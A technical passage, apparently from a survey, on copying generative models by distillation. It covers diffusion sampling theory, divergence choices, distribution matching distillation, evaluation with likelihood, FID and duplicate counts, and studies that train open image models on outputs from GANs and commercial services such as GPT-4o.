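With d dimensions and about L²d/ε² steps, the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the data's is then of order ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. Halving it requires a network twice as accurate and four times as many steps.

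Earlier proofs excluded data with several well-separated clusters, or required the score to be accurate everywhere. The last assumption requires accuracy only on average, which is much easier to achieve because the training data contain hardly any examples from regions where the density is very low.

Real pictures may violate the smoothness assumption, since they can lie on a thin surface where the score grows without limit as the noise disappears. Chen and colleagues handle this by stopping slightly early, which produces output close to a faintly noisy version of the data. The data then need only have bounded values. The number of steps still grows only as a power of d, but the power is large. For images of 64 by 64 pixels, the factor that depends on dimension is around 10^28. The theorem therefore explains why sampling works in principle, but gives little indication of how many steps a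 real image generator needs.

An energy function gives only the score of the clean data, so sampling from it has to rely on Langevin dynamics, which can get stuck in one cluster. The theorem requires the scores of the noisy versions, which show how the clusters connect.

The same access also gives approximate densities. *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known identity that relates an item's density to its denoising errors. One adds noise to the item at every level, measures how badly an ideal denoiser recovers it, and subtracts a known amount. A lower total means a higher density. The paper proves that a learned score function can replace the ideal denoiser, with a number of calls that grows roughly as L · d²/ε². The resulting estimate is within a small factor of the true density for all but a small share of items.

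Under these bounds, computing a likelihood requires a score function about √d times more accurate than drawing a sample does, or about 110 times for 64-by-64 images. The estimated densities also don't necessarily add up to 1, and Chewi and colleagues know of no general way to normalize them.

Because a score function provides densities as well as samples, it must sometimes be hard to learn. Chewi and colleagues use this to show that if the densities in a family are hard to estimate from samples, its scores are too, provided they are smooth. Mixtures of many normal distributions in high dimensions are an example, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem called learning with errors is hard. It is not known whether learning only a sampler for these mixtures is equally hard. If it is easier, they would be another case in which a student can learn to generate samples but not to compute their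 probabilities.

Image services return only finished pictures, which restricts copying in practice. A copier needs the teacher's weights to use training methods that query its score function.

### Diffusion language models

Text consists of separate tokens, which can't be made slightly noisy, so diffusion language models usually add noise by replacing tokens with a mask symbol. The network receives a text with a random share of its tokens masked and predicts the missing ones from the context on both sides. To generate text, it starts from a row of masks and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order. In 2025, developers applied this method to large models, including the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA and Google DeepMind's experimental Gemini Diffusion.

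Pauline and colleagues treat masking as another type of noise in the same theory and derive a variational bound for it. The probability-flow ODE has no direct counterpart for masking, because a token jumps from masked to visible and has no velocity or divergence. The bound is therefore the standard way to estimate a text's likelihood.

The gap between the bound and the true probability is easiest to see in a model that fills in one token at a time in random order. For each order, the chain rule gives the probability of the text as a product. The model's actual probability is the average of these products over all orders, and a text of 1,000 tokens has about 4 × 10^2,567 orders. The bound instead averages the logarithms of the products, which a program can estimate from a manageable number of randomly masked copies of the text. If a two-token text has probability 0.10 in one order and 0.05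 in the other, its true probability is 0.075, while the bound, converted back from a logarithm, is about 0.071. The two are equal only when every order gives the same product, as would happen if the network's predictions were perfectly consistent.

Sampling several tokens at once is faster but changes the distribution. In the coin example, a perfect network given two masks assigns each bit a probability of 3/4 of being 1. If the sampler fills in both bits together, it draws them independently, and (1,1) appears with probability 9/16 instead of 5/8. Filling in one bit first lets the network use it to predict the other, which restores 5/8. The bound for one-token-at-a-time sampling therefore does not describe the distribution of a service that generates many tokens per step.

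An autoregressive student trained on text from a diffusion language model service can compute the exact probability it assigns to any token sequence, while the teacher's owner can compute only a lower bound on the probability the teacher assigns. Comparing the student's likelihood with this bound is slightly unfair to the diffusion model, because its true likelihood may be higher than the bound.

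## How access decides the way a copy is trained and checked

A copier can use a training method only if the teacher provides the quantities that method needs. Some methods need only the teacher's outputs, while others need the teacher's probabilities or scores for items the student has just produced. The student must also be able to compute the quantities the method needs from it, so a method that works for a normalizing flow may fail for a GAN. The table lists the main options.

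| Available from the teacher | Student with an exact likelihood | Diffusion student | One-pass student without a density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Maximum likelihood, which minimizes forward KL | A denoising loss or likelihood bound, which limits forward KL | Adversarial training, or matching each example to the nearest student sample |
| Probabilities of chosen items | Reverse KL on the student's own samples | Reverse KL, with a costly estimate of the student's likelihood | Reverse KL, with an estimate of the student's entropy |
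| Scores of noisy items | Differences between the two score functions, for continuous data | Imitation of the teacher's denoising predictions | Distribution matching distillation |

As with the energy-based teachers above, unnormalized probabilities are enough for the second row.

### Learning from samples alone

Forward KL suits a copier who has only samples. Its definition splits into two averages over the teacher's outputs:

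KL(T, S) = average of log T(x) − average of log S(x).

The first average doesn't depend on the student, so training only has to raise the second, which is the student's log-likelihood on the teacher's outputs. This is ordinary maximum-likelihood training with the teacher's outputs in place of human data, and the copier doesn't need to know what kind of model produced them. For language models, this means fine-tuning on a service's answers, which *SODA* (2026) describes as the dominant way to copy a proprietary model.

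Evaluating log S(x) for a diffusion student takes a lot of compute, but the student's denoising loss also uses only samples from the teacher. With a suitable weighting, that loss is an upper bound on the forward divergence. A GAN student has no usable log S(x), so the copier trains it against a discriminator, with the teacher's outputs as the "real" items.

Li and Malik's method trains such a student without a discriminator. It draws a batch of student samples, finds the one nearest to each training example, and adjusts the network to move that sample closer. Suppose the teacher's outputs are −1 and 1, and the student has produced 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1. All three are close to 1, but none is close to −1. The nearest to −1 is 0.8, so training moves it toward −1. Because training moves some sample toward every example, the student can't leave out a whole cluster of the data. Under certain conditions,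 this method is equivalent to maximum likelihood.

### The divergences rank students differently

If a student can represent the teacher exactly and has unlimited samples, the copier's choice of which divergence to minimize hardly matters. Otherwise, that choice can decide which student looks best. For example, suppose a teacher has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and there are two imperfect students.

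| Student | Probabilities | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Lopsided | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

The uniform student is much better by forward KL, while the lopsided one is slightly better by reverse KL. The uniform student produces the rare output about 17 times as often as the teacher does. Forward KL penalizes this only mildly, because it averages over the teacher's outputs and the rare one makes up just 2% of them. The lopsided student almost never produces the third output, which makes up nearly half of the teacher's outputs. That output alone adds 0.49 × log(0.49/0.02), or 1.57 nats, to the forward divergence. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs instead, so it gives that output a weight of only 0.02.

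In *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015), Theis, van den Oord and Bethge found the same pattern when they fitted a single bell curve to data with several clusters. Maximum likelihood produced a wide curve that also covered the empty space between clusters. Minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAN training would do with a perfect discriminator, produced a curve that fitted one cluster well and ignored the rest. They concluded that the right training objective depends on how the model will be used. For example, a compression program must give every plausible image a reasonable probability, while a program that repairs damaged photographs may need only one plausible result.

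### Reverse KL and the missing probability

To estimate the reverse divergence, the copier draws an item from the student and compares log S(x) with log T(x). The copier has to get log T(x) from the teacher itself, because a collection of the teacher's past outputs will almost certainly not include a newly generated picture or paragraph.

For continuous data, efficient training also needs the gradient of log T(x), which shows how to change x to make it more probable under the teacher. In *Probability distillation*, Huang, Ahmed and colleagues list this gradient and an invertible student as the method's two essential components. Invertibility lets the student compute log S(x) for its own samples. Parallel WaveNet met both conditions with an autoregressive teacher and an inverse autoregressive student.

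Even with full access, the reverse divergence can be hard to minimize. For each student sample, the gradient combines a push away from the student's centre with a pull towards the teacher's most probable region. Suppose the student is a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, and the teacher has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. The student should spread out in the wide direction, but the formula of Huang and colleagues gives only 30% of samples a net outward push. With one wide direction and nine narrow ones, the share falls to about one in 5,000.

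Real images and sounds vary in few directions compared with their number of dimensions. A student trained with reverse KL therefore tends to move quickly to the teacher's most probable items and then spread out very slowly, even if its design would allow a perfect copy. When Huang and colleagues used this method to copy an autoregressive model of handwritten digits, the student produced striped textures. They got closer matches by giving the student the noise vector behind each of the teacher's samples and training it to reproduce the sample. They call this training "instructive", because the student learns from finished examples, and reverse KL "evaluative", because the teacher only rates the student's own samples. Instructive training requires the noise vectors, which a copier with the weights can obtain but a user of a service normally can't.

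A classifier trained only on samples can sometimes replace the missing probability. In the three-output example, an ideal classifier that separates the teacher's outputs from the uniform student's would give the ratios T/S = 1.47, 0.06 and 1.47. Averaging the negative logarithms of these ratios over the student's outputs gives the reverse KL, 0.68. Li and Malik cite a related result about GANs. With a perfect discriminator, the usual generator objective minimizes the reverse KL minus a bounded quantity, which helps explain why GANs tend to drop clusters.

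In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to copy OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. Their discriminator learns to rate the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's. Its rating of each student answer is the student's reward in reinforcement learning. In a toy version with ten possible outputs, a student trained this way concentrated on part of the teacher's distribution, whereas a maximum-likelihood student spread over all of it. The discriminator had to keep learning throughout training. When the researchers froze it, the student began to exploit the discriminator's mistakes after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

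### Distribution matching distillation

Diffusion models make good pictures but need many network evaluations for each one, so their owners often want a faster copy. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023) introduced distribution matching distillation (DMD), which trains a student that needs only one evaluation per picture. DMD can minimize reverse KL without computing a density because the gradient of this divergence depends only on the difference between two score functions.

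In each round, the student turns a noise vector into a picture, and the program adds a random amount of noise to the picture. The teacher's network computes its score for the noisy picture, and a second diffusion network, trained on the student's current pictures, estimates the student's score. The teacher's score minus the student's estimated score shows how to change the picture, and backpropagation turns this into a change to the student's weights. The added noise makes the teacher's and student's distributions overlap. Without it, the teacher's density would be practically zero at many of the student's pictures, and its score there would be unreliable.

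Suppose the teacher's distribution is standard normal and the student's has the same variance but a mean of 2. After adding noise with variance 1, the teacher's score at x is −x/2 and the student's is −(x − 2)/2. The teacher's score minus the student's is −1 everywhere, so every sample moves down by the same amount until the means match and the difference is zero. Using the teacher's score alone would move all samples to 0.

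The score function does not depend on the overall scale of a density, so a student trained only to match scores can miss part of the teacher's distribution. If the teacher has two distant clusters and the student has found only one, the two scores agree almost perfectly within that cluster at low noise levels. Yin and colleagues therefore added a regression loss. They ran the teacher on a fixed set of noise vectors with a deterministic sampler, and trained the student to turn the same vectors into similar pictures. The student reached an FID of 2.62 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Their version of Stable Diffusion took 90 milliseconds per picture instead of 2,590.

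DMD uses the teacher's weights to compute the score at the student's pictures, to produce the noise–picture pairs, and to initialize both the student and the second network. Later versions described in *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) initialize both networks the same way. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) says that diffusion distillation typically relies on the teacher's scores or denoised predictions. A copier without the weights could train a diffusion model on the teacher's pictures and use it as a substitute teacher, but the substitute's errors would add to those of the student's score network. *DiffRatio* (2025) identifies errors in the teacher's and student's scores as the sources of bias in this kind of distillation, even when the real teacher is available.

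Preparing the noise–picture pairs took too much computation for larger models. For the text-to-image model SDXL, one pair takes about 5 seconds, so a single A100 processor would need about 700 days for 12 million prompts. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) dropped the regression loss. This made training unstable, because the second network did not adapt fast enough to the changing student. Updating it five times for every student update fixed this. The paper also added a discriminator that compares the student's pictures with real photographs, which lets the student correct some of the teacher's mistakes.

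Others have changed the divergence. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sorts existing methods by how they compare the noisy distributions. DMD uses reverse KL, while other methods, such as Score Identity Distillation, minimize the squared difference between the scores. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) extends DMD to f-divergences, a class that includes forward KL. The gradient is still a score difference, but it is weighted for each picture. For forward KL, the weight is the teacher's density divided by the student's.

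In text-to-image models, distribution matching distillation (DMD) may depend less on matching distributions than its name suggests. *Decoupled DMD* (2025) splits the training signal into a part that matches the distributions and a part that comes from guidance. It finds that the guidance part is mainly responsible for turning a many-step model into a few-step one, while the matching part mainly keeps training stable and prevents visual errors. Such a student quickly generates strongly guided pictures, but its distribution may differ considerably from the teacher's.

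*DMAD* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) showed that samples can replace the teacher's score in the training loss. A classifier learns to separate noisy teacher samples from noisy student samples. Its ideal logit is the difference between the two log-densities, and the gradient of that logit is exactly the score difference that DMD uses. In a test on two similar two-dimensional distributions, the classifier gradient had a mean squared error 0.14 times the mean squared size of the correct gradient. Subtracting two separately learned scores gave an error of 1.54 times that size, which is larger than the signal itself. This was one run at one noise level, but it shows why subtracting two nearly equal estimates can go wrong.

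The *DMAD* student reached an FID of 1.67 on 64-by-64 ImageNet with only the teacher's pictures as its target. These were generated in advance, so the teacher didn't have to run during training. However, the rest of the system still relied on pretrained networks. The standard image discriminators used part of a pretrained diffusion model, and for the video model MiniMax-H3, both the student and the discriminator were small modifications of pretrained weights. Copying would probably be harder for someone who has only a service's pictures and no comparable model to start from.

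### Abilities gained and lost

A normalizing flow trained on a GAN's pictures can compute a density for any picture, although the GAN's owner cannot compute one from the GAN itself. The copier first has to add noise to the pictures, because otherwise the flow could raise its likelihood indefinitely by concentrating its density on the thin surface that contains the GAN's outputs.

The copier's choice of student can matter even when the teacher is simple. Liu and Regier (2020), in *An Empirical Comparison of GANs and Normalizing Flows for Density Estimation*, trained both kinds of model on artificial data with few dimensions. After an extensive search over designs and settings, several flows modelled the data well, but no GAN did. The flows substantially outperformed WGANs, a type of GAN, even in Wasserstein distance, which WGANs are trained to minimize. For such data, a flow is the better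 choice for someone who has only samples, whether or not they need densities. The comparison did not include images.

An efficient autoregressive student of a hard OR-gate circuit will still return a probability for every string, but some of these probabilities must be wrong, however many samples it was trained on.

Distillation can also remove the ability to estimate densities. The owner of a diffusion model can do this with the probability-flow ODE, but a one-step student may have no ordinary density. *DiffRatio* points out that this can happen when the student's map from noise to pictures is not one-to-one. The student's output does have a density once noise is added, so DMD can still compare the noisy output with the teacher.

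### Rare outputs

Suppose a text generator repeats a particular sentence from its training data once in a million outputs. A copier who collects a million outputs has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

If a model produces a particular sentence with a probability of one in a million, three million outputs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating its probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million outputs. An evaluator returns the probability in one query, even for a sentence with a probability of one in a trillion.

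Querying a sentence's probability only helps if the copier already knows which sentence to submit, while a sample can contain something nobody thought to look for. The query also has no advantage for broader properties, such as whether an output mentions a certain person, because even the teacher's owner has to estimate their probability by sampling.

A student trained on samples has to extrapolate to sentences that don't appear in them. The probability it gives such a sentence may be reasonable, because the sentence resembles others in the samples, or it may be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Without access to the teacher's probabilities, the only way to find out which is to draw more samples.

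### Likelihood as a test of the copy

A check on a copy can measure how good its outputs are or how closely it matches the teacher. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call the second property fidelity in their *Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. A copy can lose fidelity by producing better outputs than the teacher.

If the student has a computable likelihood, the copier can calculate its average log-likelihood on fresh outputs from the teacher. For the three-output teacher, this average is −1.10 nats for the uniform student and −2.02 for the lopsided one. The gap of 0.92 equals the gap between their forward KL divergences, 0.32 and 1.24. The copier can therefore use held-out likelihood to rank students by forward KL without knowing the teacher's probabilities.

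A copier who has only samples can't tell how far the better student is from a perfect copy. The uniform student's average log-likelihood is −1.10 nats and the teacher's own is −0.78, so the student could improve by 0.32. Without the teacher's figure, the copier doesn't know whether −1.10 is already the best possible value.

Theis and colleagues showed that a high likelihood also says little about the quality of samples. Take an excellent image model with density p, and a second model with density q that produces only noise. Now draw from the first 1% of the time and from the second 99% of the time. Almost every sample is noise, but

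log[0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x)] ≥ log p(x) − log 100,

so the log-likelihood of any image falls by at most 4.61 nats. On CIFAR-10, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. A loss of 4.61 nats is about 0.002 bits per dimension, which would disappear in rounding. The argument depends on the number of dimensions. For items with only a few possible values, a loss of several nats would be obvious.

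A lookup table of training images with imperceptible noise added fails in the opposite way, producing excellent samples but assigning unseen images a very low likelihood. If this table replaces the noise in the mixture above, 99% of the samples look perfect, and the log-likelihood falls by at most 4.61 nats.

The noisy mixture is an unacceptable student for a copier who wants to generate images, but it can still be useful for other tasks, such as repairing damaged photographs. The good model assigns the visible part of a photograph a much higher probability than the noise model does, so the good model determines almost the entire reconstruction.

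When the student has no likelihood, the kernel density estimate is a poor substitute. It was off by hundreds of nats for GANs, and Theis and colleagues found that it can score a wrong model higher than the true distribution. On handwritten digits, a simple clustering method scored 313 nats, while samples from the true distribution scored 243.

### Comparing sets of outputs

Most published results for image students use FID, which can't detect any difference that leaves the means and covariances of the image features unchanged. For example, a feature that is always −1 or 1, with equal probability, has mean 0 and variance 1. A feature that follows a standard normal distribution is usually between −1 and 1, but it has the same mean and variance, so FID treats the two as identical.

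Researchers also usually compare the student's pictures with real photographs rather than with the teacher's. The improved DMD student of 2024 reached an FID of 1.28 on 64-by-64 ImageNet images, while its teacher reached 2.32 with the ODE and 1.36 with a random sampler, according to figures collected by Yu and colleagues. The student's lower FID means its pictures are better by this measure, but it also shows that the student differs from its teacher. To test how closely the student copies the teacher, the copier would compute FID between the student's pictures and the teacher's.

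In *DMAD*, Yu and colleagues directly test what FID misses by training students against teacher samples, real images or both. The last three columns are for four-step students of SDXL, tested on captions from the COCO photo collection. Patch FID computes FID on small crops to check fine detail, and CLIP measures how well a picture matches its caption (higher is better).

| Trained against | ImageNet FID | SDXL FID | SDXL patch FID | SDXL CLIP |
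|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher samples and real images | 1.24 | 14.47 | 19.88 | 0.328 |
| Teacher samples only | 1.67 | 21.37 | 23.70 | 0.325 |
| Real images only | 1.30 | 13.85 | 26.03 | 0.312 |

The SDXL student trained without any teacher samples has the best ordinary FID but the worst detail and caption match. Selecting a copy by FID alone would therefore favor this student.

Checking copies of text models has similar problems. Chi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate answers to 500 test prompts. Their best student scored 52.1 and its teacher 51.7, but the student had already scored 50.0 before any copying. The rating doesn't measure how similar the two models are. A student trained by ordinary fine-tuning shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the adversarially trained student did, yet scored lower. Which student is the better copy depends on whether the goal is to match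 the teacher's wording or the quality of its answers.

### Counting duplicates

Pictures can all look convincing even if the student produces only a small range of them. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a test based on the birthday paradox, the fact that among 23 people two are more likely than not to share a birthday. If a generator chooses among N equally likely pictures, the chance of at least one duplicate in M samples is about

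1 − exp(−M² / 2N).

Duplicates become likely when M is around the square root of N. In the test, a program draws a batch of samples and picks out the 20 most similar pairs. A person then decides whether the two pictures in any pair are essentially the same.

DCGAN, an early GAN, was trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Batches of about 400 of its faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests it could produce fewer than 400², or 160,000, distinct faces. For another design, ALI, duplicates were this frequent only in batches of about 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. On CIFAR-10, a GAN that produced unusually realistic pictures gave duplicates in samples of 50 cars or 50 frogs, but for ships it took 500 samples. In each experiment, the duplicates did not closely match any training image, so the generators had not simply memorized their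 data.

A model can produce duplicates even when its total range is large. If one picture has a probability of 10% and the rest are spread over billions, 20 samples will include that picture at least twice 61% of the time. Arora and Zhang argue that such an imbalance would itself be a failure. In a copy, it is a failure only if the teacher lacks it, so the copier should run the test on both models. The test is harder to apply to blurry pictures, because people can't tell whether two of them show the same thing. A batch without duplicates is also weak evidence that the copy is accurate, since the student may be producing a wide variety of the wrong pictures.

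### When every discriminator fails

In the same experiments, the variety of faces grew roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. An earlier theoretical result had predicted this kind of limit, because a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect that a generator has a fairly small set of outputs. A larger discriminator seems the obvious remedy for both training and checking a copy.

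*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that this remedy has a limit, under a standard cryptographic assumption. For a broad class of target distributions, there is a small generator that no discriminator network of polynomial size can distinguish from the target, although the two distributions are far apart in Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance samples from one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. The discriminators may be much larger than the generator, but their output must not change too sharply with the input.

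The construction uses a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from truly random bits. If it turns 1,000 random bits into 2,000, it can produce at most 2^1,000 of the 2^2,000 possible strings. Nearly all strings of that length differ from every one of its outputs in more than 200 places, but an efficient discriminator still cannot tell its outputs from random strings. Chen and colleagues also built such a generator from a well-known candidate and trained neural networks to detect its outputs, but the networks failed.

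The theorem assumes that there are local pseudorandom generators, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Cryptographers have strong evidence for this but no proof. The theorem also concerns a deliberately constructed generator and gives no reason to think that ordinary training would find one. Someone who only wants convincing outputs may not care about a difference that no efficient test can detect.

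The difference would matter to someone who wanted the copy's probabilities. Suppose the teacher is the pseudorandom generator and the student tosses 2,000 fair coins. No efficient test can distinguish their samples, and the student gives every output of the teacher a log-likelihood of −2,000 bits. But the teacher uses only 1,000 random bits, so its own average log-likelihood is at least −1,000 bits, and the forward divergence between the two is at least 1,000 bits.

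## Copying image generators

Image services return only finished pictures, so people who copy them train on samples alone. Researchers can most easily measure how closely a copy matches the original when the original model is small and its training data are public. *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hu and Pang, 2021) is an early controlled study of this kind.

### A controlled test with GANs

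Hu and Pang used two GAN designs, PGGAN and the weaker SNGAN, as both teachers and students. They trained the teachers on about 200,000 celebrity faces from CelebA or on 126,000 photographs of churches, all shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. To copy a teacher, they collected 50,000 of its pictures and trained a student from scratch with those pictures in place of real photographs.

The study separates two goals, both measured by FID, where lower is better. "Accuracy" compares the student's pictures with the teacher's, and "fidelity" compares the student's pictures with the photographs the teacher learned from. Zhao and colleagues use "fidelity" differently, to mean closeness to the teacher. Someone who wants a substitute for the teacher needs accuracy, while someone who wants a company's private image collection needs fidelity, which Hu and Pang describe as stealing the training distribution.

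The table gives the results for faces.

| Teacher | Student | Student to teacher (FID) | Student to real photos (FID) | Teacher to real photos (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | PGGAN | 1.02 | 4.93 | 3.40 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 | 3.40 |
| SNGAN | PGGAN | 1.39 | 9.57 | 7.60 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 | 7.60 |

With an FID of 1.02 between them, the student is clearly much closer to its teacher than the teacher is to real faces. Hu and Pang call this a perfect extraction, which goes too far because FID can miss some differences. The strength of the student also mattered more than whether its design matched the teacher's, since a PGGAN student copied an SNGAN teacher far better than another SNGAN did.

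A GAN's pictures may be easier to learn from than photographs. An SNGAN trained on all the real faces reached a distance of 7.60 from them, while one trained only on 90,000 PGGAN pictures reached 7.38. The difference could be due to chance, but the second SNGAN had less than half as many pictures to learn from. Hu and Pang suggest that the PGGAN is a simpler function than the process that produces real photographs.

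### Why copies lose rare kinds of pictures

Every student in the table is further from the real photographs than its teacher. To find out why, Hu and Pang sorted the training faces into 30 clusters by their image features and counted how often each model produced faces in each cluster. The PGGAN teacher produced too many faces in the common clusters and too few in the rare ones, and the students exaggerated both errors. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between cluster shares was 0.0041 for the teacher and the photographs, 0.0018 for the PGGAN student and the teacher, and 0.0091 for the student and the photographs.

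Suppose that 2% of the training faces wear a hat, and that each round of training cuts a rare group's share by a quarter. The teacher then draws hats in 1.5% of its pictures and the student in 1.1%. The likely cause is that GANs tend to neglect parts of their training data, which happens here once when the teacher is trained and again when the student is. Chance in sampling would not explain the student's drop, because a batch of 50,000 pictures from the teacher contains about 750 hats, give or take 27.

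Collecting more samples helps only a little, because they all contain the teacher's errors. Increasing the number of samples from 50,000 to 70,000 reduced the PGGAN student's distance to the real faces from 4.93 to 4.65, and 90,000 samples reduced it to 4.44, still well above the teacher's 3.40. Adding some of the teacher's training photographs helped slightly more. Adding 20,000 photographs to the 50,000 samples gave a distance of 4.54, adding 40,000 gave 4.15, and adding 60,000 gave 3.78. The weakest pairing, an SNGAN copying an SNGAN, gained most, improving from 17.32 to 11.04 with a tenth of the real photographs.

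The teacher's discriminator can help too, because it estimates how many times more common a picture is in the real data than among the generator's outputs. Hu and Pang used these ratios to filter the samples with a Metropolis–Hastings procedure, similar to the accept-or-reject rule for energy-based models. If the current picture has a ratio of 2 and the next candidate a ratio of 1, the candidate replaces it half the time. In a test with 25 clusters of points, filtering raised the share of points near a cluster centre from 94.2% to 95.6%. For images, a student trained on real photographs and filtered samples generally came closer to the training data than one trained on the same photographs and unfiltered samples. But owners usually discard the discriminator after training and have no reason to publish it.

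A copy can also be a starting point for another model. Hu and Pang trained a PGGAN on 50,000 bedroom pictures from StyleGAN, which had learned from three million photographs. They then trained this copy further on classrooms. It reached an FID of 16.47, compared with 20.34 for a PGGAN that started from random weights. For kitchens, starting from the copy improved the FID from 8.83 to 7.59. Training on the generated bedrooms first therefore helped, but these results do not show whether it helped more than training on real bedroom photographs, which are freely available.

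### Training sets from commercial services

People who copy today's commercial image generators usually start with an open model that already produces good pictures and fine-tune it on the commercial service's outputs. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls this use of closed models to build training data a "rapidly dominant paradigm".

*ShareGPT-4o-Image* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) collected about 91,000 pictures from the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Roughly half were generated from text prompts, and the rest are edits of existing pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts, some by combining randomly chosen attributes, such as an object, a background and a style, and others by describing real photographs. The editing instructions cover 14 tasks, including replacing an object and changing the style.

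The student was Janus-Pro, an open autoregressive model with 7 billion parameters that represents a picture as a sequence of codes from a codebook. Chen and colleagues converted each GPT-4o picture into these codes and trained Janus-Pro by ordinary maximum likelihood, raising the log-likelihood of the codes given the prompt. Janus-Pro could not edit pictures before, so for editing tasks they also gave it the codes of the original picture and a summary of its content. During training they hid a random half of the original picture's codes to keep the model from reproducing its input.

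Training took six hours on a machine with eight A800 processors and consisted of three passes through the data in batches of 128, or about 2,100 updates. The resulting model, Janus-4o, scored 0.80 on GenEval, compared with 0.76 for Janus-Pro. GenEval uses automatic detectors to check whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Janus-4o improved most at giving each of several objects its own colour (0.58 to 0.70) and drawing two objects together (0.85 to 0.92), which accounted for most of the gain. On DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, the score rose from 84.1 to 85.7.

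The larger change was in editing, where Janus-4o scored 3.26 on ImgEdit, slightly above the 3.17 of two open editors trained on a million or more examples each. This comparison understates how much data an editor needs, because Janus-Pro had already learned about pictures and language before the training on 91,000 examples.

The improvement in ordinary generation is less certain. Chen and colleagues measured the starting value of 0.76 in their own test of Janus-Pro, but *Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same model at 0.80, which would leave no gain. Only one person did the human comparison, judging 52 generated pictures and 35 edits. For the generated pictures, this rater preferred Janus-4o 27 times and Janus-Pro 11 times, and called 14 ties. Chen and colleagues also did not fine-tune a comparison model on the same number of good photographs, so some of the improvement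 may come from additional training rather than from GPT-4o.

None of these tests measures how closely Janus-4o resembles GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues could have measured part of this by comparing the student's average log-likelihood on held-out GPT-4o pictures before and after training.

### Choosing what to ask for

Real photographs are plentiful and usually better for training than generated pictures, so Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o for kinds of pictures that are rare among photographs. Their 180,000 outputs include 38,000 fantasy scenes, such as a cube-shaped football, and 73,000 pictures that combine elements from two to four other pictures. The remaining 68,000 follow precise instructions about objects, colours and numbers, and usually have a plain background.

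They used these pictures to fine-tune Bagel, an open model that generates images by flow matching. The table compares the resulting student, Echo-4o, with Bagel and the teacher. GenEval++ is a harder version of GenEval, Imagine-Bench tests fantasy scenes, and OmniContext tests generating a picture based on several others.

| Test | Bagel | Echo-4o | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
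| GenEval++ | 0.371 | 0.679 | 0.739 |
| Imagine-Bench | 6.20 | 7.80 | 8.56 |
| OmniContext | 5.55 | 8.09 | 8.75 |

The student scored higher than its teacher, GPT-4o, on the easiest test and lower on the other three. It probably did better on that test partly because Ye and colleagues corrected the prompts. When GPT-4o drew three watches instead of the requested four, they kept the picture and changed the prompt to three. A perfect copy would make this mistake as often as GPT-4o does. With the corrected prompt, the picture becomes a good example of three watches, so the student learns to count better than GPT-4o but becomes a less exact copy of it.

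The choice of prompts seems to matter a great deal. When Ye and colleagues trained Bagel on the ShareGPT-4o-Image pictures instead, its GenEval score rose only from 0.820 to 0.838, compared with 0.895 for their own set. They suggest that many of the older prompts describe ordinary photographs, which Bagel had already learned to produce. But their set is also twice as large, and much of it resembles GenEval's prompts. They also designed two of the harder tests themselves and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, which may favour a model trained on another OpenAI model's pictures. Even so, the gains are too large to dismiss, and two other open models, OmniGen2 and BLIP3-o, also improved when trained on their set.

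Later datasets focus on editing, because before-and-after pictures of a specific change are hard to find. *GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M* (2025) contains more than 1.5 million examples made with GPT-4o. Its developers fine-tuned the open editor FLUX.1 Kontext on them and reached 3.80 on ImgEdit and 7.24 on GEdit-EN, another editing test. They report that this worked substantially better than training on the older datasets they had started from, which is stronger evidence for the teacher's contribution than a comparison with the untrained student. *OpenGPT-4o-Image* (2025) covers both generation and editing. For *Pico-Banana-400K* (2025), one Gemini model wrote the instructions, Google's image model Nano Banana carried them out, and another Gemini model checked the results. Its developers left training a student to later work.

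A copier can also obtain a kind of data that the service was not built to provide. *Visual Generation in the New Era* describes how the makers of HQ-Edit asked DALL·E 3 to draw an original picture and its edited version side by side on one canvas. They then cut the canvas in half to get a training pair for an image-editing model, although they had given DALL·E 3 only text.

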